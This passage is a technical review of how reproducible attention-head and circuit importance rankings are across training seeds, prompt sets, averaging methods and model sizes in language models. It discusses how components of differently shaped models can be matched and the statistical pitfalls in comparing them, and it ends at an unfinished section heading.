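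These percentages depend on the number of runs. A head that passes the threshold in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. The overlap between two runs is a better guide to the most agreement we could expect between models. On average, 25.6% of heads were facilitating on syntax and 52.6% on mathematics. Together with the table, these averages imply a typical Jaccard overlap between two runs of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for syntax and 0.6 to 0.8 for mathematics. The low end assumes that the heads that pass only sometimes all do so about equally often, and the high end assumes that each of them passes in either one run or nine. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by 0.15 for syntax and 0.36 for mathematics. An overlap of 0.4 on syntax between single runs on two different models could therefore be as high as the overlap between two runs on either model.

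Some heads help in one run and interfere in another. On syntax, 51% to 59% of heads interfered with the task in at least one run. This share and the share that helped in at least one run add up to between 119% and 129%, so at least 19% to 29% of heads must have done both.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that different runs find different ones. If so, a head's role depends on which other heads are open, as with the redundant components described earlier. Results for mathematics may be more stable because the task needs more of the heads, which leaves fewer alternatives. But some of the variation could come from how the gates are fitted. If a head has almost no effect, only the weak sparsity pressure moves its gate, which may end up on either side of the 0.5 threshold. Nam and colleagues' ablation tests show real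 effects for the 50 or so highest-scoring heads, but not for the many others that pass the threshold only occasionally.

### Training the same design again

A new training seed gives a model different starting weights, so researchers have to match the heads of two copies before comparing them. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this by comparing attention patterns. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its attention weights and those of every head in the same layer of another copy, averaged over 100 prompts. They then took the best match:

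stability of head h = average over other copies of (highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer)

The experiments used 50 trained copies of each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 of each version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the stability scores only slightly.

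Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights during training (weight decay), also made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Two models that perform equally well can therefore have different ceilings because their training differed. Stability also fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

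The stability score describes where a head attends, not how much the model depends on it, so a stability of 0.70 is not a ceiling on Spearman correlation. It also does not mean that 70% of heads recur. Even unrelated heads can have a fairly high cosine similarity because attention weights are never negative, and choosing the best match raises it further. Two heads can also match the same partner. To compare stability with importance, Bali and colleagues ablated heads and measured the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the two were only weakly and noisily correlated. The correlation became more negative in deeper layers, which suggests that the less stable heads there matter more. If so, the top of a causal ranking may be the hardest part to reproduce in those layers.

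#### Six copies of a 51-million-parameter model

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared copies by ablation. Xu trained a model with 8 layers of 16 heads six times on simple stories, some of which gave a secret code word and later asked for it. To choose the heads, Xu tracked how many independent directions each head's output varied in across prompts. This number jumps when a head begins to respond to the code word, so the method needs neither masks nor ablation. It selected these heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

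| Training seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | layer 0: 3, 6, 14, 15 |
| 271 | layer 6: 1, 10; layer 7: 9, 15 |
| 149 | layer 6: 2, 5, 6, 7; layer 7: 13 |
| 256 | layer 5: 10; layer 6: 2, 4; layer 7: 6, 13 |
| 123 | layer 5: 5; layer 6: 5, 11; layer 7: 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | layer 5: 7, 14, 15; layer 7: 0, 5 |

Twelve of the fifteen pairs of seeds have no selected head in common. The average Jaccard overlap is 0.04, barely above the 0.02 expected by chance. Since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, the overlap would be this low even if all six copies worked the same way. The layers are more informative. Five copies use heads in the last three layers, while the selected heads of seed 42 are all in the first. A rule that matches heads by depth would fail for seed 42, even though it has the same design as the others.

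Xu then ablated the heads selected for one copy in another. The table gives the share of code words that each model recalled correctly.

| Model | Intact | Without seed 42's heads | Without seed 271's heads | Without random heads in layers 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42, after 4,000 steps | 0.843 | 0.151 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Seed 271, after 2,000 steps | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.518 |

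Xu summarises the six-seed experiment as showing that one copy's heads have no effect in another copy. For seeds 42 and 271, this is true in only one direction. Removing seed 271's heads from the seed 42 model has no effect, but removing seed 42's heads from the seed 271 model hurts it as much as removing its own. Xu infers that both copies use the same four heads in layer 0. However, the random control for seed 271 came from layers 6 and 7, so it can't rule out that removing any four heads from layer 0 would have hurt that model. That explanation seems more likely than a shared circuit, because there is no reason for head 3 of layer 0 to have the same job in two separately trained models. In the seed 42 model, Xu did ablate four other heads from layer 0, and this had no effect.

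The two copies also behave differently on harder prompts with longer gaps and distracting words, where seed 271 reached an accuracy of 0.66 and seed 42 reached 0.33. Two copies that perform equally well on the main task may therefore have learned different things.

#### Nine copies of Pythia-14M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In nine copies of Pythia-14M, they looked for the head that attended most strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. The timing was very similar in all nine, with the largest changes in attention between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest. If the split was five to four, the head would be in the same layer in 16 of the 36 possible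 pairs of copies.

Rivière and Trott ablated heads only in the model's main release, where disabling two heads in layer 3 did more damage than disabling two others in the same layer. The comparison across seeds therefore shows that the attention pattern moves between layers, but not that its causal importance moves with it.

Attention heads may keep their functions once they have learned them in training. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training data changed from one collection of web text to another. Before and after the change, the same five heads passed the test for induction, which is copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. However, the model trained only briefly on the second collection, which was similar to the first.

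None of these experiments gives a Spearman correlation between the causal rankings of two copies, which is needed to estimate the most agreement to expect between different models. They do show that this upper limit is close to chance if researchers match heads by number, and that matching by layer can fail too.

### Changing the prompts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a circuit changes when the task stays the same but the words become rarer or more common. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. In four conditions, the researchers drew all the words in a prompt from a single frequency band. In a fifth, the control, they mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data. For each condition, they made three sets of prompts with newly drawn words.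 They ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search method, on every set with each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
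| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The first two columns are Jaccard overlaps. Circuits from different bands overlap only 0.01 to 0.03 less than circuits from the same band. Most of the disagreement appears even when the researchers draw new words from the same band.

The other columns test whether the structural differences affect function. The researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. They then measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

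transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band

The added edges raised accuracy on common words by 81% to 97% as much as on rare words. This ratio would be near 0 if the edges handled rare words in particular. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. Whole circuits were also interchangeable between draws from the same band. Their accuracy on another draw's prompts was 0.990 to 1.017 times their accuracy on prompts from their own draw.

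To check that the test could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and had a transfer efficiency of −0.06.

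Circuits from different bands still do not perform equally well on all prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words, while circuits found with common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words. The researchers' explanation is that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, supports this, because the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the difference reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was again high, at 94% to 99%.

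#### What this means for a ranking of components

These overlaps count edges, so they probably understate how stable a ranking of whole heads would be. Most of the heads that do the copying were in the part shared by all conditions, including seven of the eight that the researchers labelled as induction heads in Pythia-410M.

The instability also seems concentrated near the cutoff. Edges shared by every condition ranked well inside the cutoff on a separate importance score, EAP-IG, while edges found in only one band typically fell at or beyond it. The highest achievable agreement may therefore be greater for the few most important components than for whole circuits.

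For whole circuits of edges, the ceiling on overlap in Pythia-1.4B is about 0.39. Even if two models of that size used the same mechanism and researchers matched their edges perfectly, the overlap might be no higher. Using identical prompts for both models doesn't remove this problem, and it can make the models look more alike than they are if quirks of those prompts affect both rankings in the same way.

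*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covers one model family and two simple tasks and does not test learned masks, so its results can't be used as a ceiling for other methods. Similar instability appears in *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds circuits in Gemma 2 2B from features (directions in the model's activations). Circuits built from two random draws of example prompts had a feature overlap of 0.86 for toxic text and 0.62 for sycophancy. Interventions based on the circuits changed the model's behaviour by nearly the same amount with either draw.

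Rewording the prompts is a harder test than drawing new examples from the same template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates these two sources of variation. It offers a scoring method that reduces variation from new examples, but finds that changing the template often produces substantially different circuits. It argues that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can test every template. A ceiling on agreement measured with one template is likely to be too high for a comparison that uses several.

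The method's settings can matter even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed both the ablation value and how scores were combined across examples, and the resulting Llama circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit for the same task. A measured ceiling therefore applies only to the exact procedure that produced it.

### Averaging over runs

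Averaging raises the ceiling because random errors partly cancel. If two single runs correlate at r and their errors are independent, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts the correlation between two averages of n runs each:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.6, averaging five runs raises the correlation to 0.88, and averaging ten raises it to 0.94. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly combines the results of 1,000 random deletion masks in image models. Over 40 repeats with different seeds, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.97.

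An average over runs can be reproducible and still misrepresent the model. If two heads are substitutes, each run may fully open one head's gate and close the other's. When each head is kept in about half the runs, both average 0.5, the same as a head whose gate settles at 0.5 every time. All three heads then rank equally, although the model needs only one of the first two.

Keeping only the components that appear in every run has the opposite problem, because it can remove both substitutes. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while including edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. But if a model has four interchangeable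 heads and each of five runs picks one at random, a majority vote will discard all four about 59% of the time.

Nam and colleagues take each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs when they compare their gates with patching results. This keeps every head that can substitute for another, but it also keeps any head that scored high once by chance. On syntax, it would put about 70% of heads above the threshold. Keeping the scores from each run separate avoids this problem without losing the substitutes, which show up as heads whose gates are rarely open in the same run.

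## Lining up the components of two differently shaped models

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the model's preference for the correct name in indirect object identification (IOI). Llama-3.1-8B also has a head 7 in layer 10, but the shared numbering doesn't mean the two heads do the same thing. To test whether a head keeps its rank in another model, a researcher first needs a way to find the corresponding head there.

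Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay on the theory paper cited earlier, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job, for example because disabling them changes behaviour in the same way.
- Positional: they are in the same layer or at the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at the same point in training.
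- Relational: they interact with the same kinds of other components.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, though the others strengthen the case. Comparisons of rankings also rely on component type and the distribution of scores, which Trott does not list. The table shows what the main candidates preserve.

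| Basis of the match | What it preserves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Component type | Heads match heads, and MLP blocks match MLP blocks | Which head or block |
| Relative depth | The rough order of processing | Which head within a layer |
| Role in an independent test | The job | What to do with heads that have no known job |
| Position in a graph of interactions | Which components a head can exchange information with | Whether the task uses those connections |
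| Distribution of scores | How many components score high or low | Which components they are |

### Matching by depth

The usual depth rule scales the layer number:

partner layer = layer × (layers in the other model / layers in this model), rounded down

Matching layers by relative depth gives each MLP block a single partner, because each layer has only one, but it matches an attention head to a whole layer of heads. For example, layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, corresponds to layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. That layer has 32 heads, and relative depth doesn't determine which of them to pair with a given GPT-2 head.

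Even which layers correspond is uncertain. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares layers by which texts they represent as most alike. By this measure, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B closely resembles layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and Llama's layer 30 resembles Gemma's layer 40. The proportional formula would give Gemma layers 13 and 39. These examples are better evidence that corresponding layers come in the same order than that they sit at the same proportional depth.

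Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested depth rules on 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a small network to reconstruct one model's activations from another's and to learn which layers to draw on, then replaced the learned choice with a fixed rule. For models of comparable size, the relative-depth rule scored 0.73 on one retrieval measure, compared with 0.83 for the learned map. When the source model was smaller than the target, the scores were 0.69 and 0.81.

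Matching layers by counting back from the output worked about as well as matching them by relative depth, although the two rules can give different matches. Counting back matches layer 10 of GPT-2 small to layer 30 of the Llama model, while relative depth matches it to layer 26.

The learned maps mostly preserved the order of the layers, but each target layer drew on a band of source layers. Restricting each target layer to one source layer worsened every retrieval score. Some of this spread is expected, because the residual stream accumulates outputs, so it changes gradually from layer to layer. The spread suggests that an exact layer-to-layer match is too precise, but it does not show that heads in several layers perform the same function.

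A coarser approach is to divide each model into depth bins. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, did this for 67 models, on the grounds that heads of different models have no correspondence. They measured each head's share of the model's total attention, weighted by the size of the vectors it writes. They then grouped the shares into ten bins by relative depth and compared the bins by Spearman correlation:

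| Pair of models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| A model and a version trained from it | 0.99 |
| Same family, different size or version | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different family | 0.82 |
| Different architectures | 0.37 |
| Any pair, with each model's heads shuffled before binning | 0.00 |

These figures describe where attention is concentrated across the network's depth and involve no ablation. They also compare only ten values per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, each bin covers about 100 heads, whose order within the bin doesn't affect the result. The correlation between two random orderings of ten items has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a correlation of 0.37 for any single pair of models would mean little. The average over 2,031 pairs of different architectures is more informative.

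### Matching by role

A role test scores heads by something other than their importance for the task. One simple example is Trott's test for heads that attend to the previous token:

previous-token score = average over tokens of the attention from each token to the one before it

A score of 0.8 means the head places 80% of its attention on the previous token. Trott ran this test on nine copies each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. A single curve for how the highest score changed during training explained 95% of the variation across all the copies and sizes. The heads' positions were much less consistent. But the curve follows only the highest-scoring head in each copy, so similar timing can't be used to match the other heads. Comparing timing also requires saved training checkpoints, which most models lack.

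The test of a component's role has to be independent of the importance ranking. If a researcher pairs heads because both score high for importance, the rankings will agree whatever the heads do.

The number of heads that perform a given role may also differ between models. In Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott found two heads in layer 3 whose attention to clues about a word's meaning developed along with the model's ability to use those clues. Pythia-410M had more candidate heads, mostly in layers 1 to 4 and some in layers 22 to 24.

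Even heads that pass the same test may do different things. In the original test, the clue always came just before the ambiguous word, as in "gaseous atmosphere", so a head that only attends to the previous token could pass. When Rivière and Trott moved the clue, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", or changed its part of speech, the heads in the smaller model were less robust, while several heads in the larger model still attended to the clue.

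Comparing roles is therefore safer than comparing individual heads. A researcher can ablate all the heads with a given role together, rank the roles by the size of the effect, and compare that order between models. Ablating the heads together also makes it less likely that backup heads with the same role will hide the effect. But a match across only a few roles is weak evidence, since two random orders of four roles match perfectly one time in 24.

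Each effect also needs a control that removes random heads from the same layers. Xu repeated such a control with eight more random draws in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. The results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points in OLMo, but depended heavily on the draw in Pythia. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect. With a single draw, a role could look more important in one model than in the other because of which heads the control removed.

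Another option is to match heads directly by their attention patterns, as Bali and colleagues did for retrained copies of one design. When they allowed matches across layers, most heads still matched a head in the same layer, though middle-layer heads often matched one in a neighbouring layer. The method compares attention between every pair of tokens, so it requires both models to divide the text into the same tokens, which Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not do. For a different measurement, Maiorca and colleagues handled differing tokenizers by assigning each token's value to all the characters it covers, and this might also work here.

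A one-to-one assignment would keep heads from sharing a partner, but it leaves some heads unmatched when the models have different numbers of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and Llama-3.2-3B has 672, so at least 352 heads in the larger model would have no partner. A correlation over the matched heads would leave these out, and they could include the most important ones.

### Matching by connections

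When several heads pass the same role test, their connections to other heads can help decide which one to match. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. If three heads in a larger model pass the previous-token test, the best match for the previous-token head in a smaller model's induction circuit is the one whose output the larger model's induction head uses.

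Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, finds possible connections from the weights alone. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and a later one that reads from it through a matrix R, the strength of the connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

The double bars again stand for overall size. C ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the writer's main output directions line up with the reader's main input directions.

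Raw values of C are not comparable between models, because the chance level depends on the width of the stream. For randomly oriented matrices, the average of C² is 1 divided by that width, so the chance level of C is about 0.036 in GPT-2 small (width 768) and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B (width 4,096). A connection of 0.03 is below chance in GPT-2 small but almost twice the chance level in Pythia-6.9B. Wang therefore measures how many standard deviations C² is from chance.

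The resulting map also groups heads into communities. One community in GPT-2 small contains all five induction heads and two of the three main name-copying heads from the IOI circuit. Ablating this community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context. Matching communities would be coarser than matching heads, but it wouldn't require shared prompts or a shared tokenizer. However, the map shows which connections the weights allow, whether or not a given task uses them.

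### Comparisons that need no matched components

Some comparisons avoid matching components between models by comparing only summary measurements made within each one. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studies subject–verb agreement in several languages. It measures how similar the patching results for different languages are within each model, then compares these similarities across models without comparing head positions.

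The same approach would work for importance rankings. With six tasks, each model has 15 pairs of tasks. If the rankings for addition and logic correlate at 0.8 in one model and 0.3 in another, the relationship between the tasks differs between the models, whichever heads are involved. This comparison doesn't identify which heads differ, and overlaps within a model still have to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* keeps the top 20 heads for each language. Two random sets of 20 have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.07 in a model with 144 heads, but only 0.01 in one with 1,024.

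Researchers can also compare models using measurements of the text instead of the components. Maiorca and colleagues added up the attention that each token receives from all heads, and each model's totals correlated with the consensus of the other models at 0.87 on average. Models can give very similar amounts of attention to the same parts of a text while dividing it differently among their heads.

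### The same distribution with different heads on top

The easiest mistake is to treat similar distributions of scores as matching rankings. Nam and colleagues compared their causal head gating scores across four Llama 3 models and report correlations that average 99.2%, with a minimum of 94.92%. This might seem to show that heads keep their importance from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models' shapes rule that out:

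| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base and Instruct | 28 | 24 | 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |

The four models form six pairs, and each pair has nine correlations (three tasks with three scores each), for a total of 54. Only the two 3B models have the same shape, so a head-by-head comparison is possible for nine of the 54. For the other 45, the lists of scores have different lengths, so the correlations can only compare the distributions of scores. Nam and colleagues use them to support a claim about distributions. The heads' roles also vary between runs on a single model, so such close head-by-head agreement across models would be implausible.

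A small example shows how much a distribution leaves out. Suppose an independent test has matched four roles in two models:

| Role | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Two models can have the same importance scores, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but in opposite order when their components are matched by role. The Spearman correlation is then −1. If a researcher sorts each list before comparing them, the correlation is 1, because sorting pairs the highest score in one model with the highest in the other. Sorting therefore assumes the agreement that the comparison should test.

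Sorted lists correlate highly even when their distributions differ, because both run in the same direction. If one model's scores are evenly spread and the other's are exponentially distributed, with many low scores and a few high ones, the correlation after sorting is still about 0.87. A figure of 99.2% should be compared with that kind of baseline rather than with 0.

Similar distributions still suggest that a task needs a similar share of heads in each model, even if those heads have nothing else in common.

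Matching heads by their position in a list also fails when two models have the same number of heads. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers of 14 query heads and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12, so both have 336. If each model's heads are listed layer by layer, entry 300 is head 6 of layer 22 in the smaller model and head 12 of layer 25 in the larger one, counting from 1. A program that correlated the two lists of importance scores would pair these heads without raising an error.

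### What a "top 10%" contains

Overlap measures have a similar problem with size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components and Qwen3-4B has 1,188, so the top 10% is 24 components in Gemma and 119 in Qwen. Even if all 24 of Gemma's components have partners in Qwen's set, the Jaccard overlap is only 24/119, or 0.20. Dividing the number of shared components by the size of the smaller set instead gives 1, with a chance level of about 0.10.

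Taking the top 24 components in both models makes a Jaccard overlap of 1 possible, but 24 components are 10% of Gemma and only 2% of Qwen. The choice between a fixed count and a percentage depends on whether the question calls for comparing equal numbers of components or equal shares of each model.

#### How MLP blocks raise the overlap

Mixing heads and MLP blocks causes a larger distortion. Suppose two models both have the shape of Qwen3-4B, with 36 MLP blocks and 1,152 heads, and a researcher has matched all their components. The table gives the overlap between two top-10% sets of 119 components:

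| How the sets are chosen | MLP blocks shared | Heads shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components at random | 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.05 |
| Every MLP block, then 83 random heads | 36 | 6.0 | 0.21 |

The overlap quadruples, although the two rankings match only in rating MLP blocks as important. The number of shared heads falls by half because MLP blocks take up places in both sets.

Real rankings come close to this. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that the top 10% for an average prompt in Qwen3-4B contained 30 to 35 of the 36 MLP blocks, depending on the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is a set of 24 components, all of which can be MLP blocks. Because the model has only 26 MLP blocks, any two such sets share at least 22 of them and overlap by at least 0.85.

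Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.83 and 0.88 in the two Gemma models, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 in the Llama and Qwen models. Given the published circuit sizes, random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks would overlap by roughly 0.7 in the Gemma models and 0.2 in the others. This difference in chance overlap is larger than the observed difference, so Gemma's higher figures are not evidence that its tasks share more of their mechanism.

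Spearman correlation is less sensitive to this, but not immune. Suppose both rankings place every MLP block above every head and are otherwise random. If f is the share of components that are MLP blocks, the expected correlation is

3 × f × (1 − f)

This is 0.30 for two models with Gemma 2 2B's proportions and 0.09 for two with Qwen3-4B's.

Researchers should therefore report heads and MLP blocks separately. In the example with 36 shared MLP blocks, the overlap would be 1 for MLP blocks and about 0.04, the chance level, for heads. Researchers can measure how much each type matters separately, for example by ablating all the MLP blocks in the set.

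The figure for MLP blocks will be less certain because there are so few of them. For two random orderings of 26 blocks, the Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for Gemma's 208 heads.

### Query heads or key-value heads

In models with grouped-query attention, even the number of heads depends on whether you count query heads or key-value heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 query heads and 112 key-value heads, so the top 10% is either 78 query heads or 11 key-value heads. Pythia-6.9B doesn't use grouped-query attention and has 1,024 of each.

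The effect of disabling a key-value head can differ from the summed effects of disabling its seven query heads separately. If two of the query heads are redundant, disabling one leaves the other working, but disabling the shared key-value head removes both. If two push in opposite directions, their effects can cancel out when both are disabled. A ranking of key-value heads can therefore differ from a ranking of query heads in the same model.

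Query heads are the better default for comparisons with multi-head attention because each one has its own attention pattern and adds its own output to the residual stream, as an ordinary head does. Key-value heads are the right unit for questions about the shared information. In that case, a fair control in Pythia would ablate seven heads from one layer together, though any such grouping is arbitrary.

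The choice of unit has to be explicit, because the same reported effect can refer to ablating different numbers of heads. Venkatesh reports that an ablation in the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered accuracy on factual questions by 97.2%. The text describes this as ablating one key-value head, which serves six query heads, but the table's caption describes it as ablating all twelve heads in the layer.

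## What changes when only the parameter count changes

Models of one family share a design and a training recipe, so their importance rankings have the best chance of agreeing. But a change in parameter count usually changes the number of components too. Pythia, the family in most studies of size, has these shapes:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
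| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but a third as many heads, because it has fewer but wider layers. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads and differ in width, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. In any other pair, the number of heads changes along with the number of parameters, and either could cause a difference in the rankings.

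A claim that something stays the same across sizes can refer to three outcomes:

- Heads with the same role are at a similar relative depth.
- A role needs the same number of heads, although the larger model has more of them.
- Matched components have the same order of importance.

An importance ranking transfers from one model size to another only if the order of the components stays the same, and that order can change even when each type of component keeps its relative depth and number. For example, a small and a large model might each have a single head that attends to the previous token, a quarter of the way through the network, but that head could rank 1st for a task in the small model and 40th in the large one.

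### Chinchilla and Pythia before 2025

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied methods from circuit studies of small models to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the right letter. Just 45 of its 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter's logit. When the researchers patched in the values of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

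The study does not match any components between sizes. The 1B and 7B versions of Chinchilla chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, which is about chance with four options, compared with 68% for the 70B model. The smaller models therefore had no working mechanism to compare.

Lieberum and colleagues found that two causal rankings of components in the same model can differ. The two components with the largest direct effects on the output had much smaller total effects when patched individually. Head 18 of layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, mainly because later heads depend on its output. A comparison between model sizes therefore has to use the same kind of effect in both models.

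Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They chose four tasks that small models can do: indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only how task performance changed during training, because finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

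To find a circuit, they scored every edge with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then tested the heads in the circuits for four roles:

- Induction heads continue a sequence that has occurred before.
- Successor heads favour the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".
- Name-mover heads attend to the right name and copy it.
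- Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat.

All four roles recurred across sizes and developed after similar amounts of training. Induction heads appeared in most models after about 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues compared roles rather than individual heads by adding up each role's scores over all the heads in a circuit and rescaling the total, so the result could be the same whether one head or ten performed a role.

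#### The same algorithm with different heads

For IOI, Tigges and colleagues also compared the algorithm, which has three steps in Pythia. Some heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from that name. The name-mover heads then copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the repeated one. For each step, the researchers calculated

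share explained = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads that could act at that step

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the total size of all heads' direct effects on the output, the last step of the circuit. The corresponding shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, appeared in the larger models' circuits but not in the 160M circuit.

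These shares support a common algorithm, but they can't be used to compare rankings because they don't show how the work is divided among heads with the same role. That division can change even within one model. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost its role while head 0 of layer 11 took it on. The shares for the three IOI steps stayed fairly stable throughout. If heads can change roles this much while a model keeps its algorithm, a shared algorithm is weak evidence that two model sizes share a ranking.

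Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between parameter count and the average number of components in a circuit was 0.60 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.90 for years. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and across so few points, unrelated quantities would correlate at least as strongly as 0.72 about one time in ten. If every circuit contained the same share of its model's components, the correlation would be 0.90. The results therefore fit a fixed share better than a fixed number. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads take on the same role in larger models.

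#### A conflicting result in Pythia-1B

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports a result for Pythia-1B that seems to conflict with this account. The study chose as name-mover heads those that attended much more to the right name than to the repeated one. Ablating the top five raised IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points, from 90.4%. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the 7-point rise may be noise. But if the task depended on the name-mover heads, accuracy would be expected to fall sharply. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points, and ablating the previous-token heads lowered it by 82.

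The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Tigges and colleagues' share of over 70% covers name-mover and copy-suppression heads together. Copy-suppression heads attend to the repeated name, so some of them may be among the five heads whose ablation lowered accuracy by 33 points. Ablating those five together with the five name-mover heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model slightly prefer the wrong name. The studies also measured different effects, since Tigges and colleagues isolated each head's direct effect on the output, while ablation lets later components compensate.

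If both studies are right, name-mover heads appear at every model size but may rank low by ablation effect in at least one size. Finding heads with the same role in two models therefore doesn't establish that they are equally important in both.

### How many heads a role needs

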